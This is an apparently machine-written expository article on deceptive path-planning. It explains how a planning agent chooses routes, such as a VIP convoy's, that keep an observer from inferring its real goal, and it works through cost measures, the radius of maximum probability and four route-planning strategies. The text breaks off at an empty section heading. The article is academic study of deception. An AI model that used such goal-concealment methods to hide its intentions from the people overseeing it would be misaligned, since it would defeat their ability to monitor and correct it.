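# What it costs a planning agent to mislead an observer about its goal

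## Planning a route while someone watches

Deceptive planning is the study of how an agent can reach a goal while keeping a watcher from working out which goal it is. The agent can be anything that chooses its own actions and can be observed, such as a driver, a robot, a drone or a piece of software. The subject is part of artificial intelligence and combines two older problems, path-planning (finding a good route across a map) and goal recognition (inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far). A deceptive planner works out what a watcher would conclude from each possible route, then picks a route that leads the watcher to the wrong conclusion or to none.

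*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017), which first stated the problem formally for routes on a map, gives the stock example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations. An observer will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The shortest road may reveal the destination early, while a roundabout road requires more driving but may keep the VIP alive.

Other papers use the same setup with different cargo. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an escort driver in Paris with three possible destinations, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck carrying cash across a city. Each has an agent, an observer, a real goal where the agent will end up, and one or more decoy goals that the observer also thinks possible.

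### Plans and what they cost

A planning problem consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a start state and a goal. Every action has a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. For the convoy, the states are street corners, the actions are drives from one corner to the next, and the cost is distance. The optimal cost between two states is the lowest cost of any plan from one to the other. Masters and Sardina write it optc(a, b), and ordinary route-finding software can compute it.

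A state can include more than the agent's position. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) use a grid where some cells stay locked until the agent picks up the right key, so each state must list the agent's keys as well as its cell. An agent beside the goal but without the key may still be far from it in path cost.

So far, every action has had a predictable result. Actions in real traffic may not, and a Markov decision process can model this uncertainty. It still has states and actions, but an action now leads to one of several next states, each with a fixed probability, and each move earns a reward or incurs a cost. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. Since the agent can't know in advance which states it will pass through, it needs a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. A policy is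 a rule for choosing an action in every state, either by naming one action or by assigning a probability to each. The best policy has the highest expected total reward (or the lowest expected total cost), usually with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) models a drive across Manhattan this way, with random travel times based on real speed data. Sometimes the goal is itself a reward function, and the agent has to hide which of several reward functions it is trying to maximise, as in Liu and colleagues' model of a Paris driver.

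### How the observer guesses

To mislead an observer, the agent needs some idea of how the observer reasons. Most of this work assumes that the observer expects the agent to be roughly efficient. If the agent's moves so far make sense for a trip to the embassy but would be a detour on the way to the museum, the observer will judge the embassy to be the more likely goal.

Ramírez and Geffner quantified this in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). In one example, an agent walks across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. The walk doesn't fit a lowest-cost path to any of the goals, so an observer who assumed perfect efficiency would have to rule them all out. Ramírez and Geffner instead compare, for each goal, the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed moves with the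 lowest-cost plan that doesn't. After six moves, the difference in cost is about 3.2 for goal A and about 0.8 for goal C, so C is more likely than A. A, B and C are the most likely goals until the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E alone, the agent's actual goal, after the eleventh.

On a map a much simpler sum will do. Masters and Sardina take an agent that started at s and now stands at n, and define the cost difference of a goal g as

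optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

This is the optimal cost of reaching the goal g from the agent's current position, minus the optimal cost from the start. It begins at zero, falls as the agent gets closer to g, and rises as the agent moves away. A lower value makes g look more likely to be the agent's goal.

An exponential rule turns cost differences into probabilities:

P(g | n) ∝ P(g) × exp( −[optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)] / α )

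P(g) is the probability the observer gave goal g before the agent moved, and most papers set it equal for all goals. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each goal by the total over all goals makes the probabilities add up to one. A goal's probability falls exponentially with its cost difference divided by alpha.

Alpha (α), the expected efficiency, measures how closely the observer expects the agent to follow lowest-cost paths. A low alpha means very closely, so even a small detour counts as strong evidence. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, call it the level of inefficiency the observer expects, which perhaps makes it easier to remember what high and low values mean. Ramírez and Geffner use a constant β that corresponds to 1/α. Savas and colleagues, and later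 Suttle and colleagues, replace the optimal cost with a smoothed version that includes every route to the goal and gives low-cost routes the most weight, but the rule has the same form.

### An example with two goals

For example, a convoy might drive through a city of square blocks, at a cost of 1 per block. Its real goal is an embassy six blocks east and six blocks north of the start, with an optimal cost of 12. The decoy goal is a museum ten blocks due north of the start, with an optimal cost of 10. Alpha is 2, and the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely.

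| Convoy's place | Cost to embassy | Cost to museum | Cost difference, embassy | Cost difference, museum | Probability of embassy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 east, 3 north | 6 | 10 | −6 | 0 | 95% |
| 6 north | 6 | 4 | −6 | −6 | 50% |
| 8 north | 8 | 2 | −4 | −8 | 12% |
| 1 east, 10 north | 9 | 1 | −3 | −9 | 5% |

At the corner eight blocks north, the embassy is 8 blocks away (six east and two back south) and the museum is 2. The cost differences are 8 − 12 = −4 for the embassy and 2 − 10 = −8 for the museum. Changing the signs and dividing by alpha gives 2 and 4. Their exponentials are 7.4 and 54.6, so the embassy's share of the total is 7.4 / 62, or 12%.

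Being closer to a goal does not by itself make that goal more likely. When the convoy is six blocks north of the start, it is four blocks from the museum and six from the embassy, but the two are equally likely destinations because it has moved six blocks closer to both.

### The route drops out

The formula uses only the start and the current location. Suppose the convoy drives ten blocks up to the museum, turns round, and comes back down to the corner three blocks east and three north of the start. After this 20-block drive, the observer gives the embassy a 95% probability of being the goal, the same as if the convoy had driven straight to that corner in six blocks.

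This looks like a mistake, but it follows from the arithmetic, as Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved. The road already driven costs the same whichever goal the agent has in mind, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. With 20 blocks behind it, the convoy's trip to the embassy would come to 26 blocks against an optimal 12, a waste of 14. A trip to the museum would come to 30 against 10, a waste of 20. Had the convoy taken the direct road to that corner, the waste would have been 0 and 6. The gap is 6 either way, and the exponential rule responds only to gaps. (Ramírez and Geffner's probability formula differs slightly, and there only the ranking of the goals is sure to stay the same.)

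The cancellation requires that the observer know where the agent started, that the agent's location capture everything relevant about its state, and that the agent have passed the observed places in the order seen. All three conditions hold for plain route-finding. Even then, the short formula can rank goals differently from Ramírez and Geffner's original in one unusual case, when the observed places lie on optimal routes to several goals and every optimal route to at least one of those goals passes through them.

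Masters and Sardina had airport security in mind. A passenger may criss-cross the terminal for a newspaper and a coffee, but a guard who knows only where the passenger entered and where they are now can rank the boarding gates by how likely each is to be the destination, and the ranking will be the same as if cameras had recorded the whole route. The guard can even work out the rankings for every location in the terminal before anyone walks in. A deceptive agent can do the same, so it can look up what this observer would believe if the agent stood at any given point on the map.

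The formula has an obvious flaw as a model of a human observer, though. Masters and Sardina concede that it cannot distinguish an agent who walks straight towards a gate from one who has zigzagged between many, even though the first arguably deserves a higher probability for that gate. The same flaw appears in the last row of the table, where the convoy has driven up to the museum, failed to stop, and gone one block further. A human watcher would rule out the museum, as Masters and Sardina noted in their 2017 paper, but the formula still gives it a probability of 95%.

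The observer is also naive, meaning it does not expect deception, and passive, meaning it only watches. Much of the field still assumes such an observer. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, assume a passive observer who expects agents to follow an optimal path. Masters and Sardina defend the assumption of naivety for a first or only encounter but accept that an observer who met the same agent repeatedly would adapt. Cao and colleagues let the observer learn from one trip to the next, and Suttle and colleagues let it interfere with the road.

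### Truthful steps and deceptive steps

Masters and Sardina use the probability of each goal at each place to define when an agent is deceiving. A step is truthful if the real goal is then more probable than every other goal. Otherwise, even if the real goal is tied for most probable, the step is deceptive. Of the five places in the table, only the corner three east and three north is truthful. If all goals start out equally probable, every route begins with a deceptive step, and it ends with a truthful one because the observer sees the agent stop at its goal. Each such route therefore has a last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful.

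The definition draws on the military strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who held that all deception works by simulation ("showing the false") or dissimulation ("hiding the true"). In route-finding, simulation means making a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. Masters and Sardina measure it by subtracting the real goal's probability from the decoy's, which eight blocks north of the start gives 88% minus 12%, or 76 percentage points. Dissimulation means keeping the real goal from standing out. They measure it by entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the goals. At the corner six blocks north, the two goals are equally likely, so entropy is at its maximum. A step that simulates always dissimulates too, because the real goal can't stand out when a decoy looks more likely. The difference matters to the VIP because successful simulation sends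 the assassin to the wrong address, while successful dissimulation leaves the assassin with no reason to choose any address, and the assassin may still guess right.

Price and colleagues reject part of this. They call an action truthful if it begins an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, even when it suits a decoy equally well. They argue that an observer who correctly believes the real goal is one of several possible goals holds no false belief, and so has not been deceived. On this view, the first six blocks north are truthful because they lie on an optimal route to the embassy. If only actions outside every optimal plan count as deceptive, then deception always makes the route worse than optimal, by definition. On Masters and Sardina's definition, a deceptive route can still be optimal, since one path can be the best way towards several goals at once. Their definition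 is more useful for the convoy, which is safer when the observer can't tell the embassy from a decoy and so doesn't know where to send the assassin.

An agent can mislead an observer only to a limited extent without lengthening its route, because misleading actions often lead away from the real goal, which it still has to reach. On the example map, the convoy can drive six blocks north and then turn east, which keeps the observer's odds even for half the trip and takes 12 blocks, the same as any other shortest route. If it drives eight blocks north before turning, the observer gives the museum an 88% probability, but the trip grows to 16 blocks, a third longer than the shortest route. Driving all the way to the museum first makes the trip 20 blocks.

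## How the cost of deception is measured

The convoy in the example has three routes to the embassy. It drives 12 blocks if it turns east after six blocks, 16 if it turns after eight, and 20 if it goes to the museum first. The extra cost of a deceptive route is its cost minus the optimal cost, so these routes have extra costs of 0, 4 and 8 blocks. Because four extra blocks matter more on a trip of 12 blocks than on one of 120, researchers usually divide this difference by another quantity, but they don't all use the same one.

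### Longer than the shortest route

The most common measure is the length of the path divided by the length of the shortest path. Both Liu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues report it. The 16-block route has a ratio of 1.33, or an extra cost of 33%. The ratio has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues built an agent that mixes deliberately irrational moves with sensible ones. At its most irrational setting, some of its paths were more than four times as long as the shortest path.

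Price and colleagues divide by the cost of the deceptive plan instead. Their "deception cost" for a plan π is

(cost(π) − cost(π*)) / cost(π)

where π* is an optimal plan. This is the share of the agent's whole bill that pays for deception. If a plan costs twice as much as an optimal one, half of its cost pays for deception, so its deception cost is 0.5 while its extra cost is 100%. However long the plan gets, its deception cost stays below 1.

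If the extra cost is a fraction x of the optimal cost, then the deception cost d is x / (1 + x), and conversely x is d / (1 − d). Masters and Sardina, for example, tested two strategies that kept every step deceptive for as long as the map allowed. The paths cost 248.7 and 375.2 on average, compared with 215.9 for the shortest paths, so they were 15.2% and 74% too long and had deception costs of 0.132 and 0.425. The two measures are nearly equal for small detours, but the deception cost grows more slowly as detours get longer. The second strategy has almost five times the extra cost of the first, but only about three times the deception cost.

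The 15.2% and 74% figures come from dividing one average by another, which gives long trips more weight. Suppose deception lengthens one trip from 10 blocks to 20 and another from 100 to 110. The total distance rises from 110 blocks to 130, or 18%, but the individual increases are 100% and 10%, which average 55%. The 18% is more useful for estimating a fleet's total fuel bill, and the 55% for estimating the increase on a typical trip.

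### Reward given up

Where the agent earns rewards, the usual measure is the fraction of the best possible reward that it loses. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, call this the revenue loss and define it as

(R* − R) / R*

where R* is the expected total reward of the best policy without deception and R is that of the deceptive policy. They simulated the defence of a computer network in which three decoys draw attention away from one real agent. Their three kinds of deception kept 97.39%, 98.69% and 98.30% of the best reward.

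Those losses sound tiny, but the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The agent in this network earns a baseline of 10 at every step, minus penalties such as 3 when an attacker has exploited it and 5 when it defends itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the best policy averages 8 per step and a deceptive one averages 7.8, a loss of 2.5%. Without the baseline, the same two policies average −2 and −2.2, so deception increases the average penalty by 10%. In a process that runs indefinitely, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the total for every policy by the same amount, so it changes the percentages without changing which policy is best.

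Route-finding has the same problem if reaching the goal earns a reward. Liu and colleagues give their agent 10,000 for arriving and Cao and colleagues give theirs 100, and both subtract 1 for each horizontal or vertical move. If deception lengthens a trip from 50 such moves to 100, the total reward, without discounting, falls from 9,950 to 9,900 on the first scale, a loss of 0.5%, and from 50 to zero on the second, a loss of 100%. A claim that deception reduces reward by only a few percent therefore means little unless readers know what the rest of the reward is for. Both papers avoid this problem by reporting path length.

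### Which actions cost extra

All these measures give one number for a whole trip. It is also possible to trace the extra cost to particular actions. Let h(n) stand for optc(n, g), the optimal cost from place n to the real goal g. An action that costs c and takes the agent from n to n′ adds this much to the trip:

c + h(n′) − h(n)

This is the cost of the action plus the change in the optimal cost of the rest of the journey. Adding it up over a whole path π from s to g makes almost all the h terms cancel, because the sum includes each place's remaining cost once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only h(g), which is zero, and −h(s) survive:

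sum of [c + h(n′) − h(n)] = cost(π) − optc(s, g)

The right-hand side is the extra cost.

No action can contribute less than zero. One way to reach the goal from n is to take the action and then follow an optimal plan from n′, at a total cost of c + h(n′), so the optimal cost h(n) can't be higher than that. The two costs are equal exactly when the action begins an optimal plan from n, so the action contributes zero in that case and a positive amount otherwise.

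On the 16-block route, the convoy's first six blocks add nothing. The seventh costs 1 and takes the convoy from six blocks away from the embassy to seven, so it adds 2, and the eighth adds 2 for the same reason. The turn east and the remaining blocks add nothing, because the convoy is then taking the lowest-cost route to the embassy from where it is. The total is 4, as expected. The convoy incurs all of its extra cost while driving away from the embassy, even though it covers some of the extra distance on the way back.

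The same calculation works when actions have random outcomes. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves that, in decision processes with a fixed number of steps, the expected reward a policy loses compared with the best policy equals the expected sum of its one-step losses. A one-step loss is the expected reward the agent gives up by taking its chosen action now, rather than the best one, and behaving optimally afterwards. This result is a variant of one that Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

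Liu and colleagues use a sum of this kind to model the observer's reasoning. For each possible reward function, the observer adds up the one-step losses of the agent's actions so far, and the smaller the total, the more likely the observer considers that reward function. For the agent's real reward function, this total is also how much the agent has sacrificed, so a sacrifice misleads the observer only if the same actions would lose less under some other reward function.

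An observer can also check a plan one action at a time without doing the full calculation. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) presents an algorithm that labels an action suboptimal if it was not among the predicted next actions and the estimated distance to the goal has grown. This rule would flag the convoy's seventh block, but it would miss an action that has a cost and leaves the agent as far from its goal as before, which the full calculation counts as extra cost.

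### Whether deception can be free

Price and colleagues count an action as deceptive only if it is not part of any optimal plan. Each such action adds to the sum above, so under their definition deception always has a cost, and no experiment could show otherwise.

On Masters and Sardina's definition, which counts ties as deceptive, it can be free. On the 12-block route the embassy and the museum are tied at the start and at each of the next six corners. Seven of the 13 places on a shortest route are therefore deceptive, at no extra cost. (The reverse can happen too. An agent can take a wasteful route on which its real goal looks the likeliest throughout, and so pay extra without deceiving anyone.)

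Even on their definition, though, only ambiguity can come without extra cost. At any point on the map, the distance the agent has wasted with respect to a goal is the distance it has driven plus that goal's cost difference under their formula. Eight blocks north of the start, the cost differences are −4 for the embassy and −8 for the museum, so the convoy has wasted 4 blocks if it is going to the embassy and none if it is going to the museum. Waste can't be negative, so whenever the museum's cost difference is 4 lower than the embassy's, a convoy going to the embassy must have wasted at least 4 blocks. On any map, an agent that makes a decoy's cost difference lower than the real goal's by some amount adds at least that amount to the cost of its route. If the observer starts out thinking the goals equally likely, a tie may add no cost, but making a decoy look likelier than the real goal always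 does.

Price and colleagues count every action in an optimal plan as truthful, so they wouldn't call it deception when such a plan misleads an observer. But in their tests on grid problems, one goal-recognition program failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of the average optimal plan. An agent that wants to hide its goal can therefore benefit without departing from an optimal plan.

### A score for value for money

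Price and colleagues measure how much deception an agent achieves relative to its cost. They calculate a plan's deceptive quantity by dividing the number of actions they define as deceptive by the total number of actions. They then divide the deceptive quantity by the deception cost to get the deception score. If the plan costs no more than an optimal plan, the deceptive quantity and the deception cost are both zero, and they set the score to zero.

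For the convoy, the figures are as follows.

| Route | Blocks | Extra cost | Deception cost | Deceptive actions | Deceptive quantity | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn after 6 blocks | 12 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn after 8 blocks | 16 | 33% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Museum first | 20 | 67% | 0.40 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The two scores are both 0.5 because every deceptive plan scores exactly 0.5 on a grid where the agent moves in four directions at a cost of 1 per move. Price and colleagues don't report this result, but it follows from the definitions in a few steps.

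If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. All paths to a given goal therefore have an odd number of moves from one colour and an even number from the other, so the remaining distance switches between odd and even with every move. It also can't change by more than one, because the agent could step back. Each move therefore changes the remaining distance by exactly one, with or without walls. A move that brings the agent closer adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the extra cost, and a deceptive move, which takes it further away, adds 1 + 1 = 2. A plan of L moves with k deceptive ones has a deceptive quantity of k/L and a deception cost of 2k/L, so the ratio of quantity to cost is one half for any k above zero.

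So on such a grid, the score only separates plans that include a deceptive move from plans that don't, and can't rank the deceptive ones. The published averages fit this. Three strategies averaged 0.50 over ten grid problems, and all the other averages are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each problem scored either 0.5 or zero. If so, an average of 0.40 means only that the strategy left the optimal routes in eight of the ten problems.

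One worked example in the paper seems to contradict the calculation. It gives a score of 0.8 to plans with one deceptive action and a deception cost of 0.25. The optimal plan in that example costs 6, so a deception cost of 0.25 implies a plan of 8 actions. One deceptive action in 8 gives a deceptive quantity of 0.125, not the paper's 0.2, and the corrected score is 0.5.

Scores do vary in other settings, but they measure something rather narrow. When all actions cost 1, the length of the plan cancels out and the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the extra cost. A plan with few deceptive actions can therefore score high if it adds little extra cost for each one. Price and colleagues give a grid example with keys and padlocks, where an optimal plan costs 24. They compare a plan that costs 48 and has 14 deceptive actions with one that costs 30 and has 4. The first scores 14/24,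 or 0.58, and the second scores 4/6, or 0.67. The second scores higher because its extra cost per deceptive action is 1.5, compared with 1.7 for the first.

This can favour pointless behaviour. Picking up a useless key costs 1 and doesn't change the remaining distance, so it adds 1 to the extra cost, while a wrong turn adds 2. If the agent could also stand still at a cost of 1 per turn, a plan that stood still a few times and otherwise followed an optimal route would score 1, the highest possible score when every action costs 1. But standing still doesn't suggest any goal. It seems safer to report the extra cost and the amount of deception separately, and to judge the deception by what an observer would believe.

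### Deceiving for longer and deceiving further

The amount of deception is also hard to measure, because an agent that doesn't mind the cost can add as many deceptive steps as it likes. Masters and Sardina compare two paths to the same goal. The last deceptive point comes at step 312 on the first path, with 200 steps still to go, and at step 203 on the second, with 10 to go. The first path deceives for longer, but the second keeps the observer from recognising the goal until the agent has almost reached it.

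They therefore ignore the distance walked and measure how much of the real job the agent has done. The path completion at a place n is

optc(s, g) − optc(n, g)

or the optimal cost from the start minus the optimal cost from n. It works like the progress figure in a project plan, where wasted effort counts for nothing and only the remaining work matters. It can go down as well as up. The convoy has a path completion of 6 when it is six blocks north of the start, but only 2 when it reaches the museum, because the embassy is then ten blocks away.

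Masters and Sardina compare paths by their path completion at the last deceptive point. Suppose that on each of its three routes the convoy turns east, drives until it is level with the embassy, and then goes south if it needs to. On the 12-block route the last deceptive point is the corner six blocks north, where the convoy turns. On the 16-block route it is two blocks after the turn, and on the 20-block route it is four blocks after the turn. All three points are six blocks from the embassy, so the path completion is 6 each time, even though the number of deceptive steps grows from 7 to 11 to 15.

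The convoy could circle a city block next to the museum indefinitely. Each lap adds four deceptive steps and four blocks of driving but doesn't change the path completion at the last deceptive point.

Two related measures also don't change with added laps. Masters and Sardina define the deceptive density of a path as one divided by its number of truthful steps, which is 1/6 for all three routes. Cao and colleagues count the steps the agent takes after the last deceptive point, and that count is six for each route.

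The best kind of deception depends on what the observer will do. If the assassin sets out as soon as the destination is clear, the VIP needs to be as close to the embassy as possible at that moment, and path completion is the right measure. The 12-block route then does as well as the others and adds no distance. If the assassin has to choose an address by a certain time, it may be worth driving further to keep up the false impression until then. The longer routes also create a stronger impression. The museum's probability reaches 88% on the 16-block route and 98% on the 20-block route, but never exceeds 50% on the 12-block route.

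## The cheapest path that hides its goal for as long as possible

All three of the convoy's routes have their last deceptive point six blocks from the embassy, and no route on that map could have one closer. At every corner fewer than six blocks from the embassy, the observer thinks the embassy is the more likely goal, whichever route the convoy took. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability. It depends on where the start and the goals are, not on the route, so an agent can calculate it before setting off and then look for the cheapest route that stays deceptive up to that distance.

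### How close to the goal the deception can last

The radius of maximum probability for a goal g is the largest distance r such that g is more probable than every other goal wherever the optimal cost of reaching g is less than r.

Every point inside the radius is truthful, so the last deceptive point on a path must be at least r from the goal. Path completion at that point therefore can't exceed optc(s, g) − r, and a path that is still deceptive at exactly r from the goal hides it for as long as any path can.

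An agent could find r by checking places further and further from its goal until one turned out to be deceptive. Masters and Sardina found a shortcut that uses no probabilities, only three optimal costs. Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cost between the two goals. Somewhere on a cheapest route between the goals there should be a place where the observer thinks them equally likely. Call its cost to the real goal β (a distance here, unrelated to Ramírez and Geffner's constant). Its cost to the decoy is then c − β. If the observer started with equal probabilities, the goals tie where their cost differences are equal:

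β − a = (c − β) − b

2β = c + a − b

β = (c + a − b) / 2

For the convoy, a is 12, b is 10, and the embassy and the museum are 10 blocks apart, so β is 6.

This finds a tie on the road between the goals, but some deceptive place elsewhere on the map might conceivably be closer to the real goal. The triangle inequality rules that out. Travelling from the real goal g to the decoy g′ by way of any place n costs at least c, so if roads cost the same in both directions, optc(n, g′) is at least c − optc(n, g). If n is deceptive because of this decoy, the real goal's cost difference is at least as high as the decoy's:

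optc(n, g) − a ≥ optc(n, g′) − b ≥ c − optc(n, g) − b

Rearranging gives optc(n, g) ≥ (c + a − b) / 2, which is β. The two sides can be equal only if n lies on an optimal path between the two goals. An agent that stays deceptive until its remaining cost to g is β must therefore pass through a point on such a path, and the detour to that point determines how much the deception adds to its total path cost.

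With several decoys, the agent calculates β for each and picks the smallest. For the VIP with five possible destinations, this requires nine shortest-path calculations, five from the start to each destination and four from the real goal to each of the other four.

The observer's expected efficiency doesn't appear in the formula because it affects how confident the observer is, not which goal the observer thinks is most likely. Redoing the calculation with unequal starting probabilities adds (α/2) × ln(P(real goal) / P(decoy)) to β. If the convoy's observer initially thought the embassy three times as likely as the museum, the radius would grow by 1.1 blocks. If the observer suspects the real goal strongly enough at the outset, the start falls inside the radius, and the agent may have nothing left to hide.

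On a real map there may be no junction exactly β from the goal, and β is then only a lower bound on the true radius. In a grid example in their 2019 paper, Masters and Sardina allow diagonal moves and get a β of 3.53, but along a route between the goals, one cell is 3.41 from the goal and the next is 4.82. On a grid with four directions and unit costs, β is exact, because the chessboard argument makes c + a − b even, so β is a whole number of moves. The radius also gives no information about places outside it. In Masters and Sardina's example, an agent about 10 units from one goal is most probably heading there, while an agent only about 4 units from that goal is most probably heading for the other.

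Subtracting β from a gives the most path completion an agent can have at its last deceptive point:

a − β = (a + b − c) / 2

An agent can get the same distance closer to its goal before revealing it, whichever of the two goals is real. In Masters and Sardina's example, one goal is 11 units from the start, the other is 8, and the goals are 9 units apart. The radii are 6 and 3 respectively, so the agent can get 5 units closer to either goal before revealing it. The two trips can share this part of the journey, at least by this arithmetic. The shared part is zero if the start lies on a cheapest route between the goals, because the first step towards one goal is then a step away from the other.

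At the other extreme, the real goal lies on the way to the decoy, so b = a + c and the radius is zero. Masters and Sardina give the example of a passenger who boards a Circle Line train on the London Underground at Edgware Road and may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street. Their formula can't distinguish between the three stations while the train is on its way to King's Cross, the first of them. A passenger going to King's Cross therefore hides the destination until getting off, at no extra path cost.

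### The same detour on a grid and on open ground

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0), its real goal is at (10, 10), and the decoy is at (−10, 10). The goals are 20 apart and equally far from the start, so β is 10 whether the agent must follow a grid of streets or can travel in straight lines. The point (0, 10) is 10 from each goal. An agent that goes due north to that point and then due east travels 20 in total and stays equally far from both goals until it turns.

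| Path | Length on a four-way grid | Extra cost | Length in straight lines | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 20 | 0% | 14.1 | 0% |
| North, then east | 20 | 0% | 20 | 41% |
| To the decoy first | 40 | 100% | 34.1 | 141% |

The north-then-east path is 20 units long both on the grid and on open ground. On the grid, even a driver with nothing to hide has to make 10 moves north and 10 moves east, so the deceptive driver only chooses their order. On open ground, a driver with nothing to hide can take a shorter diagonal path.

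On any open four-way grid with moves of equal cost, not just in this example, an agent can stay deceptive all the way to the radius without adding a move. It does so by passing through the point whose east–west coordinate is the middle one of three, those of the start, the real goal and the decoy with the smallest β, and whose north–south coordinate is also the middle one. For the convoy, with the start at (0, 0), the embassy at (6, 6) and the museum at (0, 10), this point is (0, 6), the corner where the 12-block route turns. The point always lies on a shortest route between each pair of the three, so it is on the way from the start to the real goal and exactly β from that goal. Until the agent reaches it, each step brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount, so they stay tied.

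Walls and blocked streets can reduce or eliminate the distance an agent can travel along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. Researchers who redesign buildings or networks to make goals easier to recognise call the greatest such distance worst-case distinctiveness. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, reproduce an example in which an agent can go four steps straight ahead before it has to turn left or right towards its goal, and blocking a single move reduces the four steps to none.

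If the grid in the example allows diagonal moves at a cost of √2, the cost of the shortest path drops to 14.1. The deceptive path still costs 20, so it now costs 41% more than the shortest path, as on open ground.

### Why 41% is the most it can cost when the goals are equally far away

On an open plane, the cheapest route between two goals is a straight line, so there is only one place to aim for, β along that line from the real goal. If both goals are a distance a from the start, β is c/2 and the place is the midpoint. The start, the midpoint and the real goal then form a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the midpoint. The shortest path is the long side, a, and the deceptive path takes the two short sides. If p is the distance from the start to the midpoint,

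(p + β)² = p² + β² + 2pβ ≤ 2(p² + β²) = 2a²

The inequality holds because 2pβ ≤ p² + β², and the last step uses the Pythagorean theorem. The deceptive path is therefore at most √2 times as long as the shortest one, or about 41.4% longer. It reaches that limit when the short sides are equal, which happens when the lines from the start to the two goals form a right angle. Every point on the way to the midpoint is equally far from both goals, so the path is deceptive all the way there.

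The next table adds how much of the trip the agent can hide at that cost, measured as path completion at the last deceptive point divided by the optimal cost.

| Angle between the goals | Share of the trip hidden | Extra cost, by way of the midpoint | Extra cost, by way of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 91% | 8% | 17% |
| 30° | 74% | 22% | 52% |
| 60° | 50% | 37% | 100% |
| 90° | 29% | 41% | 141% |
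| 120° | 13% | 37% | 173% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% | 200% |

Deception gains the agent a lot for little extra distance when the goals lie in nearly the same direction, and gains it little for the distance added when they are far apart. But a low average extra distance can also mean that deception gains nothing. In the last row, the goals lie in opposite directions, so the best deceptive path is just the shortest path.

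The 41% limit doesn't survive if the goals are at different distances. Write p for a − β again. A theorem about triangles (Stewart's) gives the extra cost of going straight to the place between the goals and then straight to the real one as

√( p² + 4pβ(c − β)/c ) − p

The fraction (c − β)/c is less than 1 and approaches 1 as the decoy moves further away. With a distant decoy, the extra cost is largest when p is a third of a, and comes close to two thirds of the cost of the shortest path. For example, if the decoy is very distant and the real goal is 3 km away, the agent may have to drive almost 3 km to a point still 2 km from the real goal, for a total of nearly 5 km.

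The points where the two goals are equally likely form a curve that bends around the nearer goal, and a straight line between two points on that curve passes through the area where the nearer goal is likelier. If the nearer goal is the real one, an agent that drives straight to the place between the goals is therefore truthful on the way and deceptive again on arrival. To stay deceptive, it has to follow the curve, which is a little longer.

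### Four ways to plan the route

Masters and Sardina use the term "target node" for the place the agent should aim for. Their software finds one by starting at the real goal and following a cheapest route towards the decoy with the smallest β until it reaches the first node at or just beyond that distance. They then compare four strategies for getting from the start to the real goal.

The simplest deceptive path is an optimal path to the decoy followed by an optimal path from there to the real goal. Every step is deceptive until the agent passes the target node on its way back. The path costs b + c, which exceeds the optimal cost by 2(c − β), twice the distance between the target node and the decoy. For the convoy, that distance is 4 blocks, so the detour adds 8. Unlike the model observer, a human watcher would realize that the decoy wasn't the goal once the agent drove past it.

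Their second strategy skips the decoy and takes an optimal path straight to the target node, then an optimal path to the real goal. No path through the target node is cheaper, but the plan doesn't ensure that the agent stays deceptive on the way there. On the convoy's map, the corner two blocks east and eight north of the start is another point six blocks from the embassy where the embassy and the museum are equally likely goals, so it can serve as a target node. If the convoy drives two blocks east and then eight north, the goals are tied at the start and again at the target, but the embassy is likelier at all nine corners in between. The last deceptive point comes as late as the map allows, yet the assassin can correctly pick the embassy as the likelier goal for most of the drive.

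The third strategy tries to avoid this by biasing the search. A*, the standard algorithm for finding routes, explores places in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Masters and Sardina multiply that estimate by a constant greater than 1 for any place that appears closer to the real goal than to the decoy, so that A* takes the decoy's side of the map when it has a choice. For the convoy, this would favour going north before east.

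The fourth strategy removes every truthful node from the map before the search reaches the target node, then finds the cheapest path through what is left. Masters and Sardina call this pruning. A path always remains because the path through the decoy is deceptive until the target node. The result is the cheapest path through the target node that stays deceptive until it gets there, and it never costs more than the path through the decoy.

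Masters and Sardina's method doesn't necessarily find the cheapest path that stays deceptive to the radius, because there may be several possible target nodes. The convoy example has five, each six blocks from the embassy and on a shortest route between the embassy and the museum. The trip takes 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 blocks, depending on which target the planner aims for, and only the 12-block trip is as short as the direct route. The method picks one target from one route between the goals, and where several routes are equally short, the choice is arbitrary.

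### Fifty trips across two game maps

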